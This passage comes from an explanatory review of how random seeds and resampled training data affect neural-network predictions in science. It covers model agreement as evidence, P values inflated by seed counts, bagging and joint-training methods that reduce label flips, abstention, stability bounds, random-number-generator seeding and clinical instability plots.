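Their example of a proper comparison is between two simulations of an epidemic. One represents the people of Italy individually, with realistic households and contacts. The other divides the population into small geographical cells and moves people between them. The researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so any agreement would have to come from two different ways of describing how disease spreads. A chemist studying the enzyme could get closer to this standard by comparing a network's prediction from molecular fragments with a physical calculation of how the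 molecule fits into the enzyme.

Models with different structures can still agree because they share an error. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked under what conditions agreement among climate models, which are far more varied than copies of one network, would show that a prediction is likely to be true or should make scientists more confident in it. She then checked whether the climate models of the time met those conditions. For predictions about interesting hypotheses, she concluded that none of the arguments she considered allowed scientists to infer from agreement alone that the prediction was likely to be true.

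In terms of the likelihood ratio, the models must be likely to agree if the hypothesis is true and unlikely to agree if it is false, and there must be a reason to believe the second condition holds. The invented laboratory had a reason because it had counted how often ten networks were unanimously wrong about molecules with known answers. Climate scientists cannot do the same for predictions about 2100, because the climate of that year has not yet been observed.

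Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks Parker's critics and followers have blamed the models too much. He argues that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude one another, and that the problem in much of climate modelling is that they don't. If that is right, the case for treating agreement between networks as evidence is stronger for labels than for explanations. A molecule either blocks the enzyme or does not, so networks that agree on "blocks" have at least chosen between exclusive answers. But "this fragment matters" and "that fragment matters" can both be true, so agreement on the first does not count against the second.

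### Which rival models should count

Scorzato shows that it is too much to require agreement from every model that fits the data. For any scientific prediction, there are infinitely many models that fit all the existing data and predict something else. A large enough neural network, for example, can fit the existing data together with any extra answer someone chooses to add. Requiring all such models to agree would therefore rule out every prediction in science.

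Some models therefore have to be left out, and Scorzato regards choosing which ones as the central difficulty in judging reliability. Statistical methods can compare models within a chosen class but cannot justify the choice of class. In established sciences, researchers tend to agree on the serious rivals. Scorzato proposes that these are the models that offer the best compromises between accuracy and simple assumptions. For networks with billions of weights, almost any small change gives a model that is about equally complex and accurate, so the class has no clear boundary. An error bar describes only the small class of models used to compute it, whether those are ten seeds or ten architectures.

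This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single, final measure of a network's reliability, but less so for someone willing to make a narrower claim, such as "Nine of ten networks with this design, trained on these data, label the molecule active." That claim states which class of networks it covers and leaves open what other designs would predict, so readers can judge whether the class includes the alternatives they worry about.

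### P values from fifty seeds

*Identification of chemical features for improved outer membrane permeation in mycobacteria* (Lepori, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a prediction's stability across random seeds can be mistaken for evidence about the world. The researchers used a fluorescence assay to measure how well 1,572 compounds get through the outer membrane of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, then trained a network called MycoPermeNet on the results. On 157 test compounds with core structures absent from the training data, its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the measurements, and the correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.74.

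The researchers then designed new compounds and used the network to predict which would get through best. They trained it 50 times with different seeds and compared the 50 predictions for one compound with the 50 for another. The P values were very small, all below 10⁻¹⁴ for three short protein-like molecules. The researchers wrote that the close agreement among the runs "validates the robustness of the model" and used the P values to define the significance of the predicted differences.

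A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Because the researchers repeated the training, a "real" difference here means a difference in the average prediction over all possible seeds, not a difference in the molecules themselves.

Suppose the predictions for two compounds differ by 0.1 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of s = 0.3 across seeds. With n seeds, the standard error of the average difference is s/√n. If the average stays at 0.1, a simple test gives:

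| Seeds | Standard error | P value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.000002 |

The laboratory used more computer time between the first row and the last but made no new measurements. With enough seeds, it could make almost any nonzero difference statistically significant. MycoPermeNet's typical error on the test compounds was 0.75 on its scale, so a predicted difference of 0.1 could easily have the wrong sign, although errors on similar compounds may partly cancel.

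The study's smallest P values are probably close to the limit set by the number of seeds. The figure captions list the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs predictions from the same seed, although the methods section lists the unpaired rank-sum test. The smallest possible P value from the signed-rank test is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all n runs rank two compounds the same way. For 10 seeds that is 0.002, and for 50 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Unanimous runs would therefore produce P values like those reported for the protein-like molecules whether the predictions were right or wrong.

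Biologists call a similar mistake pseudoreplication, as when someone weighs one mouse 50 times and analyses the results as if they came from 50 mice. The 50 runs are still useful because they show that the network's ranking does not depend on the seed, just as the repeated weighings show how steady the scales are. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of stability "results reproducibility" and distinguishes it from "inferential reproducibility", in which the wider conclusion also holds when the experimental setup changes.

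Besides reporting the P values, Lepori and colleagues made the compounds and tested them. In one series, based on an existing drug candidate, the network had ranked three versions as better at getting through the membrane and one as worse. The three scored 1.1 to 1.3 on a measure where lower is better, and the other scored 2. The measurements also agreed with the predictions for the protein-like molecules. These laboratory results are few, but they are much stronger evidence than the P values because they could have shown that the predictions were wrong.

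### Predictions that someone checks

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that philosophers worry too much about neural networks because they overlook how scientists often use them. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for believing them. A network that suggests an idea doesn't need to be trustworthy in the way that evidence for the idea does.

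In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, proposed a formula, found knots that violated it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if every retrained copy had relied on different measurements.

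If the network had highlighted the wrong measurements because of its random seed, the mathematicians could still have lost months of work or given up on a true theorem. Retraining it a few times before starting on a proof would have been an easy precaution, but the theorem's credibility did not depend on retraining.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that proof settles mathematical claims, while the empirical sciences need physical experiments. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against formal rules, gives the same result wherever the proof came from. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this without knowing anything about a network that produced the proof.

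Empirical checks are less conclusive, as Duede's other case shows. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. By comparing its predictions with known physical quantities, they found three measures of stress that explained nearly all the variation in its output. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified on its own merits, because it fits basic physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory. However, aftershock records that helped the researchers choose the three measures cannot also serve as a fresh test of how well the theory predicts.

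The chemist's example shows how an assay can take over the burden of proof. Suppose it detects 95% of active molecules and gives a false positive for 1% of inactive ones, so that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95. Suppose also that its errors are unrelated to the networks' errors. The chemist began with a 20% chance that the molecule was active:

| Evidence from the networks | Chance before the assay | Chance after a positive assay |
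|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 96% |
| 6–4 split | 27% | 97% |
| All 10 agree | 71% | 99.6% |

Once the laboratory has assayed a molecule, it hardly matters whether the networks agreed about it. Their disagreement affects how many molecules the laboratory has to test for each success, and therefore the cost of testing.

The strength of the networks' evidence matters a great deal when active molecules are rare. If only one molecule in 1,000 is active, a positive assay result alone raises the chance that a molecule is active to about 9%, because false positives outnumber true ones. If the networks also unanimously predicted that it was active, the chance would rise to 49%. A laboratory in that position would normally repeat the assay or use a different one.

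A check must also be independent of whatever could have misled the network. Lepori and colleagues tested most of their new compounds with the same kind of assay that had produced the training data. A match shows that the network can predict the assay's results, but it would not reveal whether the assay measured something other than passage through the membrane. For the protein-like molecules, they also used mass spectrometry to measure how much of each compound built up inside a related bacterium, and the result was consistent with the assay results. Using a separate technique in this way is close to what Wimsatt means by triangulation.

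The assay also showed that, in the series based on the drug candidate, compounds that crossed the membrane better were no better at stopping bacterial growth. The network's task was only to predict passage through the membrane, so this result did not make its predictions wrong. But a chemist who read its ranking as a measure of how well the compounds worked as drugs would have been misled, and retraining the network with more random seeds would not have revealed the problem.

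Independent checks are not always available. Scorzato gives the example of safety-critical systems that must act before anyone can verify an output. Researchers also tend to check the positive predictions. If a network rejects 99,000 of 100,000 compounds and the laboratory tests the rest, the assay can confirm the successes but cannot show how many active compounds the network missed. A paper that reports "no other compound in the library blocks the enzyme" relies on the network's predictions for all 99,000, so the sceptical argument applies in full.

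Scientists can use the same network's predictions either as suggestions or as findings. Scorzato lists protein structure prediction among the uses in which an independent check supplies the reliability, while Duede gives it as a case in which scientists treat the output as a finding in its own right. Both descriptions can be correct. A biologist who uses a predicted structure to decide which part of a protein to alter will learn from the experiment whether the choice was good. But one who publishes the predicted structure as the protein's actual shape has no such check, and needs to know whether another training run would have given a different shape.

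## Methods that make predictions more stable

Training several networks and averaging their outputs is the simplest way to make predictions more stable, because random differences between training runs partly cancel. How much this helps depends on whether the networks differ only in their random seeds or also in their training data. Other methods penalise disagreement between networks during training, or withhold a prediction when the networks disagree.

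### Averaging over seeds or over data

A deep ensemble consists of K networks that share a training set and have different seeds. Each network gives a molecule a probability of being active, and the ensemble reports the average. Averaging K separate runs divides the seed part of the variance by K. It leaves the data part alone, because all K networks learned from the same examples:

variance of a deep ensemble = data part + (seed part)/K.

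In the invented melting-point example, the data part of the variance was 24 and the seed part was 12. An ensemble of five networks reduces the total variance from 36 to 26.4, and the standard deviation from 6 °C to 5.1 °C. If the laboratory always retrains on the same data, only the seed part matters, and an ensemble of five reduces the standard deviation from 3.5 °C to 1.5 °C.

Bagging, which Breiman proposed in 1996, gives each network its own random resample of the training set as well as its own seed. A laboratory that repeats the procedure on the same pool of molecules draws new resamples each time, so averaging reduces both parts:

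variance of bagging on one pool = (data part + seed part)/K.

If the three samples in the example were resamples of one pool, using five networks would reduce the variance to 7.2 and the standard deviation to 2.7 °C. Using a new pool would restore some of the variation.

Both methods require training K networks, storing them all, and running all of them for each prediction. Distillation trains one more network to imitate the ensemble's output, so that only this network has to be stored and run afterward. But *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* points out that it is unclear whether this network's predictions are as stable as the ensemble's.

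### Training networks to agree

If one network gives a molecule a 55% chance of being active, another network will reverse the label only if its probability is at least five points lower. Labels therefore change less often between networks if the networks are more confident or if their probabilities are closer together. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* describes a method designed to do both. It trains two networks side by side on the same data and adds two terms to the loss. One rewards confident predictions, and the other penalises the symmetric KL divergence between the two networks' outputs. After training, the developer keeps only one of the networks, and it can be either, so a prediction takes no more computation than usual.

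On standard image collections this reduced disagreement and sometimes raised accuracy, and the agreement penalty did better than distilling an ensemble. It isn't obvious why a penalty within one pair should make separately trained pairs agree. A plausible reason is that a quirk present in only one network adds to the loss, so both networks tend to lose behavior that depends on their own seeds. The reward for confidence needs more caution because it can raise a network's confidence without improving its accuracy.

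*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes an earlier, similar test on advertising data. The researchers trained two networks jointly, picked one arbitrarily, and measured how much its predictions changed when they repeated the process.

Prastalo and Jablonka adapted joint training to small scientific datasets. In their method, twin-bootstrap, networks A and B each learn from their own resample of the training pool. At every step the program minimises

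loss = (A's error on its own batch) + (B's error on its own batch) + λ × (symmetric KL between A and B on both batches),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is bagging with two networks. After training, the program averages the two outputs.

To choose λ, Prastalo and Jablonka tried six values from 1 to 300 on BACE and took the largest that kept accuracy within two percentage points of an ordinary network's, which was 300. They then used this value on the other eight datasets. They estimate that the method needs about twice as much computation as one network, but the true figure is probably higher, since each network has to process both batches.

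### Which methods reduced label flips

Prastalo and Jablonka compared these methods on their nine chemistry datasets. The table gives the share of test labels that differed between two retrainings:

| Dataset | One network | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging with 2 | Bagging with 5 | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| CYP2D6 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
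| Pgp | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BBBP | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| AMES | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Bagging with five networks cut flips by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Twin-bootstrap cut them by a median of 65%, but by only 16% on the liver-injury data (DILI), the smallest set. Deep ensembles gave no consistent reduction, and neither did averaging many runs of one network with random units switched off or averaging the weights saved during the second half of training. Weight decay, which had reduced disagreement between seeds on CIFAR-10, made no detectable difference on the three chemistry datasets where it was tested.

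The design of the comparison favours bagging, however. To imitate new data, Prastalo and Jablonka trained each single network or deep ensemble on one resample, which contains about 63% of the pool's molecules. Bagging drew a fresh resample for every member, so five members together saw about 99% of the pool. With enough members, any two bagged ensembles would make identical predictions, because both would average over the same possible resamples. A laboratory that measured a thousand new molecules would have a different pool, so its bagged predictions would still change.

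The results for numerical predictions fit this reading. Averaging K independent predictions should shrink the typical difference between two averages by a factor of √K, or 29% for two networks and 55% for five. Bagging reduced it by 29–32% and 55–58% on the three datasets with numerical targets, which is about what simple averaging over one pool would produce. Some of the gain should carry over to new pools, since averaging over resamples weakens the influence of any single molecule, but the experiment does not measure how much.

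Prastalo and Jablonka credit the success of both methods to varying the data. Another of their tests suggests that the penalty in twin-bootstrap also helps. When they trained both networks of a pair on the same resample, flips still fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eleven datasets, compared with 7.7 for separate resamples. A deep ensemble also keeps the data fixed but hardly reduced flips, so the penalty must account for most of the 5.3-point fall. Training the two networks on portions of the data with no molecules in common reduced flips even more, by 10.1 points, but lowered accuracy by more than five points on two datasets.

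Twin-bootstrap lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Nearly all of the loss came from the porous crystals (MOF-thermal), where accuracy dropped by 7.1 points to about 65%, on a task where guessing scores about 52%. Tuning for that dataset lowered λ to about 15, which fully restored accuracy and still left flips 9.2 points below those of an ordinary network. That reduction was slightly smaller than the one from bagging with five networks.

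The right λ also depends on the kind of network. With a graph network or the pretrained ChemBERTa, setting λ to 300 lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points, and the same selection rule gave a value of 10 instead. Bagging has no such setting, so it is the safer choice for a laboratory that can train five networks.

Both methods also made shortlists more consistent on BACE. Two ordinary networks shared about four of their ten top-ranked molecules, two bagged ensembles of five shared six or seven, and two twin-bootstrap pairs shared about eight. On Pgp, bagging nearly halved the label flips but left the overlap at about four, while twin-bootstrap raised it to almost eight. In the simulated search for soluble compounds, all 20 runs ended with the same best compound under either method, and that compound was slightly better than the best one an ordinary network found on average.

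### Why seed ensembles worked better on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues came to a more favourable view of deep ensembles. In their study of medical images, ensembles of as few as five networks substantially reduced conflict when they could decline to answer. The chemistry results are consistent with this because the two groups varied different things. Lockfisch and colleagues changed only the starting weights of the last layer, so none of the variance came from the data and averaging over seeds could reduce all of it. In the chemistry experiments, most of the variation seems to have come from the data. Averaging over seeds should therefore help a hospital more when it retrains on the same scans than when it first adds a year's new patients.

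Lockfisch and colleagues prefer ensembles trained on the full data to bagging, partly because each bagged network sees fewer examples, which could hurt performance on rare diseases. They also note that bagging requires a lot of computation, since Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 resampled models for clinical work. The chemistry results somewhat weaken the concern about fewer examples, because bagging did not reduce accuracy in those tests and raised the graph network's accuracy on BACE by 4.5 points.

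### Declining to answer

An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a rule in which the ensemble labels an image only if every member agrees, and a doctor looks at the remaining images. They write that this "eliminates measurable multiplicity". That is true of contradictions between ensembles, but changing the seeds can still change whether a patient gets an automatic answer.

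Suppose a share p of all possible retrainings would label an image positive, and the rest negative. An ensemble of ten calls it positive with probability p¹⁰. Two such ensembles contradict each other with probability

2 × p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is never more than about two in a million. But at p = 0.9 an ensemble answers "positive" only 35% of the time and otherwise almost always abstains.

On retinal scans, two separately trained ResNet50 networks gave the same label to 94.6% of images. When an ensemble of ten, which could abstain, gave an answer, a second ensemble of ten gave the same answer 96.2% of the time. Two such ensembles are very unlikely to contradict each other, so the second must have abstained on nearly all of the other 3.8%. On breast ultrasound, agreement fell from 90.0% for single networks to 87.9% for ensembles, so a second ensemble would have abstained on about one in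 eight of the cases that the first one answered.

Requiring unanimity also becomes stricter as an ensemble gets larger. Selective ensembles, which Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2022, instead use a statistical test and abstain when the majority is too narrow to be reliable. With ten networks, an ordinary test at the 5% level would allow a prediction on a 9–1 split but not on an 8–2 split.

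A laboratory that can't train an ensemble can get part of the benefit from one extra training run. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how much two retrained networks differed on them. The 30% with the largest differences contained 48% to 83% of the label flips, depending on the dataset. A single network's own uncertainty predicted the flips less well on every dataset.

Abstention does not prevent mistakes that all the networks share. Lockfisch and colleagues found that ensembles kept giving the same wrong answers on the chest X-rays, where any two copies of the network were both wrong on at least 15% of labels.

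### A guarantee against changes of seed

These experiments don't show how many networks are enough. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, proved a result that gives a number. They were worried that in a clinical trial, a statistician whose analysis shows no effect of a drug could change the seed, rerun the analysis, find a significant effect and submit that version.

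They call a method stable if two runs on the same data give predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. The method they study is a variant of bagging. It averages V networks, each trained with its own seed on a random fraction of the data. It is stable for k inputs at once if

V ≥ [ln(2k/δ)/ε²] × (4v² + 2ε/3),

where v² is the largest variance, over those inputs, of a single member's prediction. For outputs between 0 and 1, v² can't exceed 1/4, so a researcher can always calculate a sufficient V without knowing the true variance. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives:

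| Largest tolerated difference, ε | Inputs, k | Variance, v² | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 (worst case) | 320 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 242 | 0.25 (worst case) | 906 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 (worst case) | about 30,000 |

Williams and Schuler tested the first row on simulated data for 100 people, using a network with 20 hidden units and 1,000 seeds. Without bagging, 75% of pairs of runs differed by more than 0.1 in their prediction for a new person. With 320 bagged networks per run, no pair differed by that much. The guarantee usually requires far more networks than are needed in practice, so for estimates such as a treatment effect, they also propose adding networks until the measured variation between runs is small enough.

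The theorem applies to any kind of model, provided that its outputs are bounded and the ensemble members are drawn independently. But it holds the training data fixed, so it doesn't guarantee stable predictions when the data change. The proof doesn't depend on resampling, so the same arithmetic would apply to a deep ensemble, with v² as the variance over seeds alone.

### A guarantee that covers new data

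Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, studied networks trained on independent samples. Their argument starts from an identity about two predictors and the average of the two:

mean squared difference = 2 × (E₁ + E₂ − 2E_avg),

where E₁ and E₂ are the predictors' mean squared errors and E_avg is the error of their average. Suppose a compound melts at 150 °C and two networks predict 140 and 152. Their squared errors are 100 and 4, and the average prediction, 146, has a squared error of 16. The formula gives 2 × (100 + 4 − 32) = 144, which is the square of the 12-degree difference. So if averaging two networks would barely improve on either one, their predictions must already be close.

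To apply this to networks, Eaton and colleagues use the fact that two networks with n units each can sit side by side in one network with 2n units that outputs their average. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network with n units could reach on the whole population. If both networks come within g of R_n, then

mean squared difference ≤ 4 × (R_n − R_2n + g).

Networks of a given size therefore agree if doubling the size would hardly reduce the error and if training has found nearly the best network of that size. The second condition is hard to meet because it covers every way of connecting the n units, and hard to check because nobody knows R_n for a real problem. With a few hundred training molecules, g could easily be large. The bound is also loose for individual predictions. If doubling the size would lower the error from 0.10 to 0.09 and g is 0.005, the mean squared difference can be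 as high as 0.06, or a typical difference of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result for stacking is easier to use. Stacking trains k models independently and then fits a weighted sum of their outputs. The expected squared difference between two stacked predictors is at most four times the improvement in average error from using 2k models instead of k. The theorem makes no assumption about how well the separate models were trained, but it does assume that the weights are the best possible for the population. A researcher can keep doubling k until the error on held-out data levels off.

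Neither result requires high accuracy. Eaton and colleagues give an example in which almost every available model is useless and a rare one is perfect. Small stacks would nearly always miss the perfect model, so their error would stay high and flat, and they would agree closely with one another.

### Using the spread as an error bar

A researcher can also report the variation between separately trained networks instead of averaging it away. Materials scientists do this with neural-network potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. The network assigns each atom an energy based on its surroundings, and the program adds these energies to get the total. Researchers train the network only on totals, because the quantum calculation does not normally supply energies for separate atoms.

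In *Atomic energy mapping of neural network potential*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained five neural networks to predict energies, using 350 snapshots of a vibrating silicon crystal. They took the standard deviation of the five predictions as the uncertainty of the average. The typical error was only 0.9 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, both on the training snapshots and on 150 others, but it was far larger when the researchers compressed or stretched the crystal.

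All the snapshots had the same total volume, so where some atoms were squeezed together, others had moved apart. A network could add any energy proportional to local volume, and the additions would cancel in the total. The data therefore did not determine how energy should change with volume. Training on snapshots with different total volumes mostly fixed the problem.

In a second case, a thin slab of silicon at low temperature, the networks' atomic energies were wrong by −108 meV in the interior and +76 meV at the surface. The error in the total energy was only 0.3 meV per atom, so checking the total alone would not have revealed either error.

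For an undetermined quantity like the crystal's response to stretching, separately trained networks may settle on different values, and a wide spread is then a useful warning. An error that all the networks share does not widen the spread. For one input, averaged over retrainings,

mean squared error = variance between networks + (average prediction − truth)².

Suppose the standard deviation between networks is 6 °C and the average prediction is 8 °C too high. A single network's typical error is then √(36 + 64) = 10 °C, so an error bar of 6 °C is too narrow. Averaging makes the problem worse if the researcher shrinks the error bar to match the smaller standard deviation. In the bagging example, the average of five networks had a standard deviation of 2.7 °C, but with the same shared error of 8 °C, its typical error would be 8.4 °C.

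Researchers can test whether error bars are wide enough on cases where they know the answers. If errors follow a bell curve, a bar of one standard deviation on each side should contain the true value about 68% of the time. Five networks give only a rough error bar. A good test result also applies only to cases like those tested. For example, silicon snapshots at the original volume would have been a poor check on predictions for a stretched crystal, and Pastore and Carnini's error bars for nuclear energies often failed just outside the measured region.

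### Stable predictions that are wrong

Prastalo and Jablonka acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a network that is stably wrong from one that is stably right. A program that gave every molecule the same label, for example, would never flip. In an extreme case, with λ at 300, their graph network's label flips on BACE fell from 23.0% to 7.1%, but its accuracy also fell from 74% to 58%, close to the 56% it would have scored by always guessing "inactive".

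The same thing happens less visibly when accuracy holds up. Twin-bootstrap slightly raised accuracy on BACE and cut flips to 5.7%, but most of the mistakes that used to vary between retrainings became consistent across them. The accuracy and flip rate imply that two retrainings were both wrong on about 18% of the molecules, up from 14% for ordinary networks, and each was wrong alone on only 3%, down from 8%.

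Joint training also makes agreement between networks weaker evidence that a prediction is correct. When two networks are trained to agree, the difference between them is a much less useful sign of a doubtful prediction, and an error bar based on it would be close to zero even when they were wrong. On BBB-Martins, where twin-bootstrap did best, retraining changed 0.6% of the predicted labels, but about 13% were wrong.

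## Checks and reporting standards for scientific papers

Because neither high accuracy nor a low flip rate shows that a particular prediction is right, readers need to know which checks the researchers ran. Each check changes one part of the work and tests whether the result depends on it:

| Check | What changes | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code, data and seed | Nothing | Others can obtain the same trained network |
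| Retrain with new seeds | Random choices in training | The result does not depend on one seed |
| Retrain on resampled data | Which of the available examples the network learns from | The result does not depend on a few particular examples |
| Run stress tests | The kind of input | The result holds for the kinds of input tested |
| Replicate with new data | The measurements themselves | The result does not depend on one laboratory's data |

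A paper that passes a later check still needs the earlier ones. For example, a replication may confirm a network's average accuracy even though its labels for individual molecules change when it is retrained with a different random seed.

Gundersen points out that running the original code on a second computer and getting the same output shows only that the result carries over to another computer. A team that writes its own code from the published description and collects its own data tests much more, though it should not expect identical outputs. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* describes three similar levels of reproducibility. Technical reproducibility requires the same code and data, statistical reproducibility requires the same pattern in a different sample, and conceptual reproducibility requires the effects that the model's description predicts.

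### Repeating the same training run

In *Omnipose*, Cutler, Stringer and colleagues (2022) introduced a network that outlines individual bacteria in microscope images. They trained it on about 27,500 labelled cells and tested it on about 19,500 others. They wrote that training always produces the same weights because they shuffled the training data with a fixed seed, and that therefore "no segmentation results in this study are associated with repetition or statistics".

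The fixed seed leaves open whether a network trained with another seed would outline the cells equally well.

The paper's main finding, that Omnipose did much better than its predecessor, Cellpose, on long cells, would probably hold after retraining. Cutler and colleagues found a reason in Cellpose's design. Cellpose groups pixels by moving them toward the centre of their cell, and in long cells it often found several centres and cut the cell into pieces. Omnipose does not need to find a centre, so a new seed is unlikely to remove its advantage. A gap of one or two points between similar methods would have no such explanation, so the researchers would need to retrain both.

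Using the same seed does not guarantee identical weights, because GPU arithmetic can vary between runs unless researchers make it deterministic. Gundersen considers a computational experiment fully documented only if the researchers specify the code, data, supporting software and hardware, and counts up to 42 types of choice that can affect whether a result is reproducible. Publishing the trained weights avoids many of these difficulties, because readers can then check the predictions without training a network.

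### Why one seed may not restore the random state

*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different software libraries produce the same random numbers from the same starting point. A pseudorandom number generator keeps an internal state, a block of numbers that it uses to calculate its next output and then updates. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, has a state of 624 integers plus an index marking its current position. A seed is usually a single integer, which the software expands to fill the state.

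A 32-bit seed can select about 4.3 billion starting states, but the generator has roughly 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ possible states, so almost none of them correspond to a seed. If a training run stops halfway, the program therefore needs the generator's saved state to continue exactly where it left off, unless it replays every random draw from the beginning.

Libraries also expand the same seed in different ways. Bertrand and colleagues set the Mersenne Twister to seed 42 in four Python interfaces, then gave each one the same full state:

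| Interface | First number from seed 42 | First number from the same full state |
|---|---|---|
| Python's random module | 0.63943 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, older interface | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, newer interface | 0.54199 | 0.37454 |
| PyTorch | 0.88227 | 0.88227 |

Copying the generator's full state made three of the interfaces agree. PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks, still differed because it converts the generator's output to decimals differently. The first raw output was the integer 1,608,637,542. Dividing it by 2³² gives 0.37454. PyTorch keeps only the last 24 binary digits, which form 14,802,022, and divides that by 2²⁴ to get 0.88227. On GPUs, PyTorch uses another generator, Philox, and lets users set only part of its state, so Bertrand and colleagues could not reproduce the reference sequence.

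A seed is of little use without the name and version of the library that used it. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random states for the starting weights, data order and dropout separately, along with the software, hardware and deterministic settings. These records help explain why one run failed, but they matter much less for a conclusion that holds across many seeds.

### Instability plots for individual patients

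Medical statisticians have a well-developed method for showing how retraining affects individual predictions. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels of stability: average predicted risk, the distribution of risks, predictions for subgroups and predictions for individuals. The average predicted risk can be stable even when predictions for individuals are very unstable. In one simulation, they built 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk usually stayed between 42% and 58%, but the models' estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%.

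Researchers normally have only one dataset, so Riley and Collins recommend this procedure:

1. Build the model and record its predicted risk for every patient.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample with as many patients as the original dataset.
3. Repeat the entire model-building process on the resample.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

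The instability plot shows each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the predictions from the resampled models on the vertical axis. A narrow band around the diagonal means that the predictions hardly depend on the resample. The size of the changes for patient i can also be summarized as

mean absolute change = (1/B) Σ |p_bi − p_i|,

where p_i is the original prediction, p_bi is the prediction from resampled model b, and B is the number of resamples. If the original risk is 20% and three resampled models give 15%, 24% and 27%, the mean absolute change is (5 + 4 + 7)/3, or about 5.3 percentage points. Riley and Collins call this quantity the mean absolute prediction error, but it compares models with each other and does not measure their distance from the truth.

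Riley and Collins applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial with data on 40,830 people who had had heart attacks, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. When the regression model was built on all the data, the estimated risks changed by an average of only 0.27 percentage points. With 300 patients the average was 3 points, but for a patient with an original estimate of 50%, the resampled models gave risks from 10% to 80%. The average was small because most patients had low risks, which could not change by many points. Riley and Collins therefore want papers to include the plot as well as the average.

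Repeating the entire process in step 3 is important. Riley and Collins built a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, from 752 patients, and its predicted risks changed by 1.9 points on average. When they held back 300 of those patients to adjust the predicted risks afterwards, the average change rose to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest. Resampling only the final step would have hidden much of that instability. Their examples use regression and random forests. For a neural network, each repeat should also use a new seed.

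Researchers have begun to publish these plots. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports that a child with an estimated risk of 20% had a 95% range of 10% to 30% across the resampled models. The threshold for "high risk" was 8%, so this child would almost always stay above it, but a child with an estimate near 8% could easily change groups.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure the range and the decision separately. Their first measure is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks across retrainings. Their second is the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on different sides of a treatment threshold. They retrained each model 100 times, either on new samples of 500 simulated patients or on one fixed sample with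 new seeds. These are the results for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%:

| Model | Mean accuracy, new samples | Width of range, new samples | Width of range, new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 26 points | 0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 73.6% | 39 points | 11 points |
| Network with two hidden layers | 73.0% | 49 points | 14 points |

In these results, new seeds produced a range just over a quarter as wide as new samples did, although Miller and Blume describe the effects of seeds and data as comparable. A hospital that tested only new seeds would have greatly underestimated how much its predictions could change with a new sample of patients. With 5,000 patients per sample, the ranges narrowed to 8 points for logistic regression and 13 to 15 for the networks.

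Miller and Blume argue that when hospitals choose between two models that are about equally accurate, they should give a lot of weight to the stability of individual predictions. This is reasonable, but their simulation favours logistic regression because the data came from a logistic regression model. If the true relationship between the predictors and the outcome were more complicated, logistic regression could give predictions that are stable but wrong.

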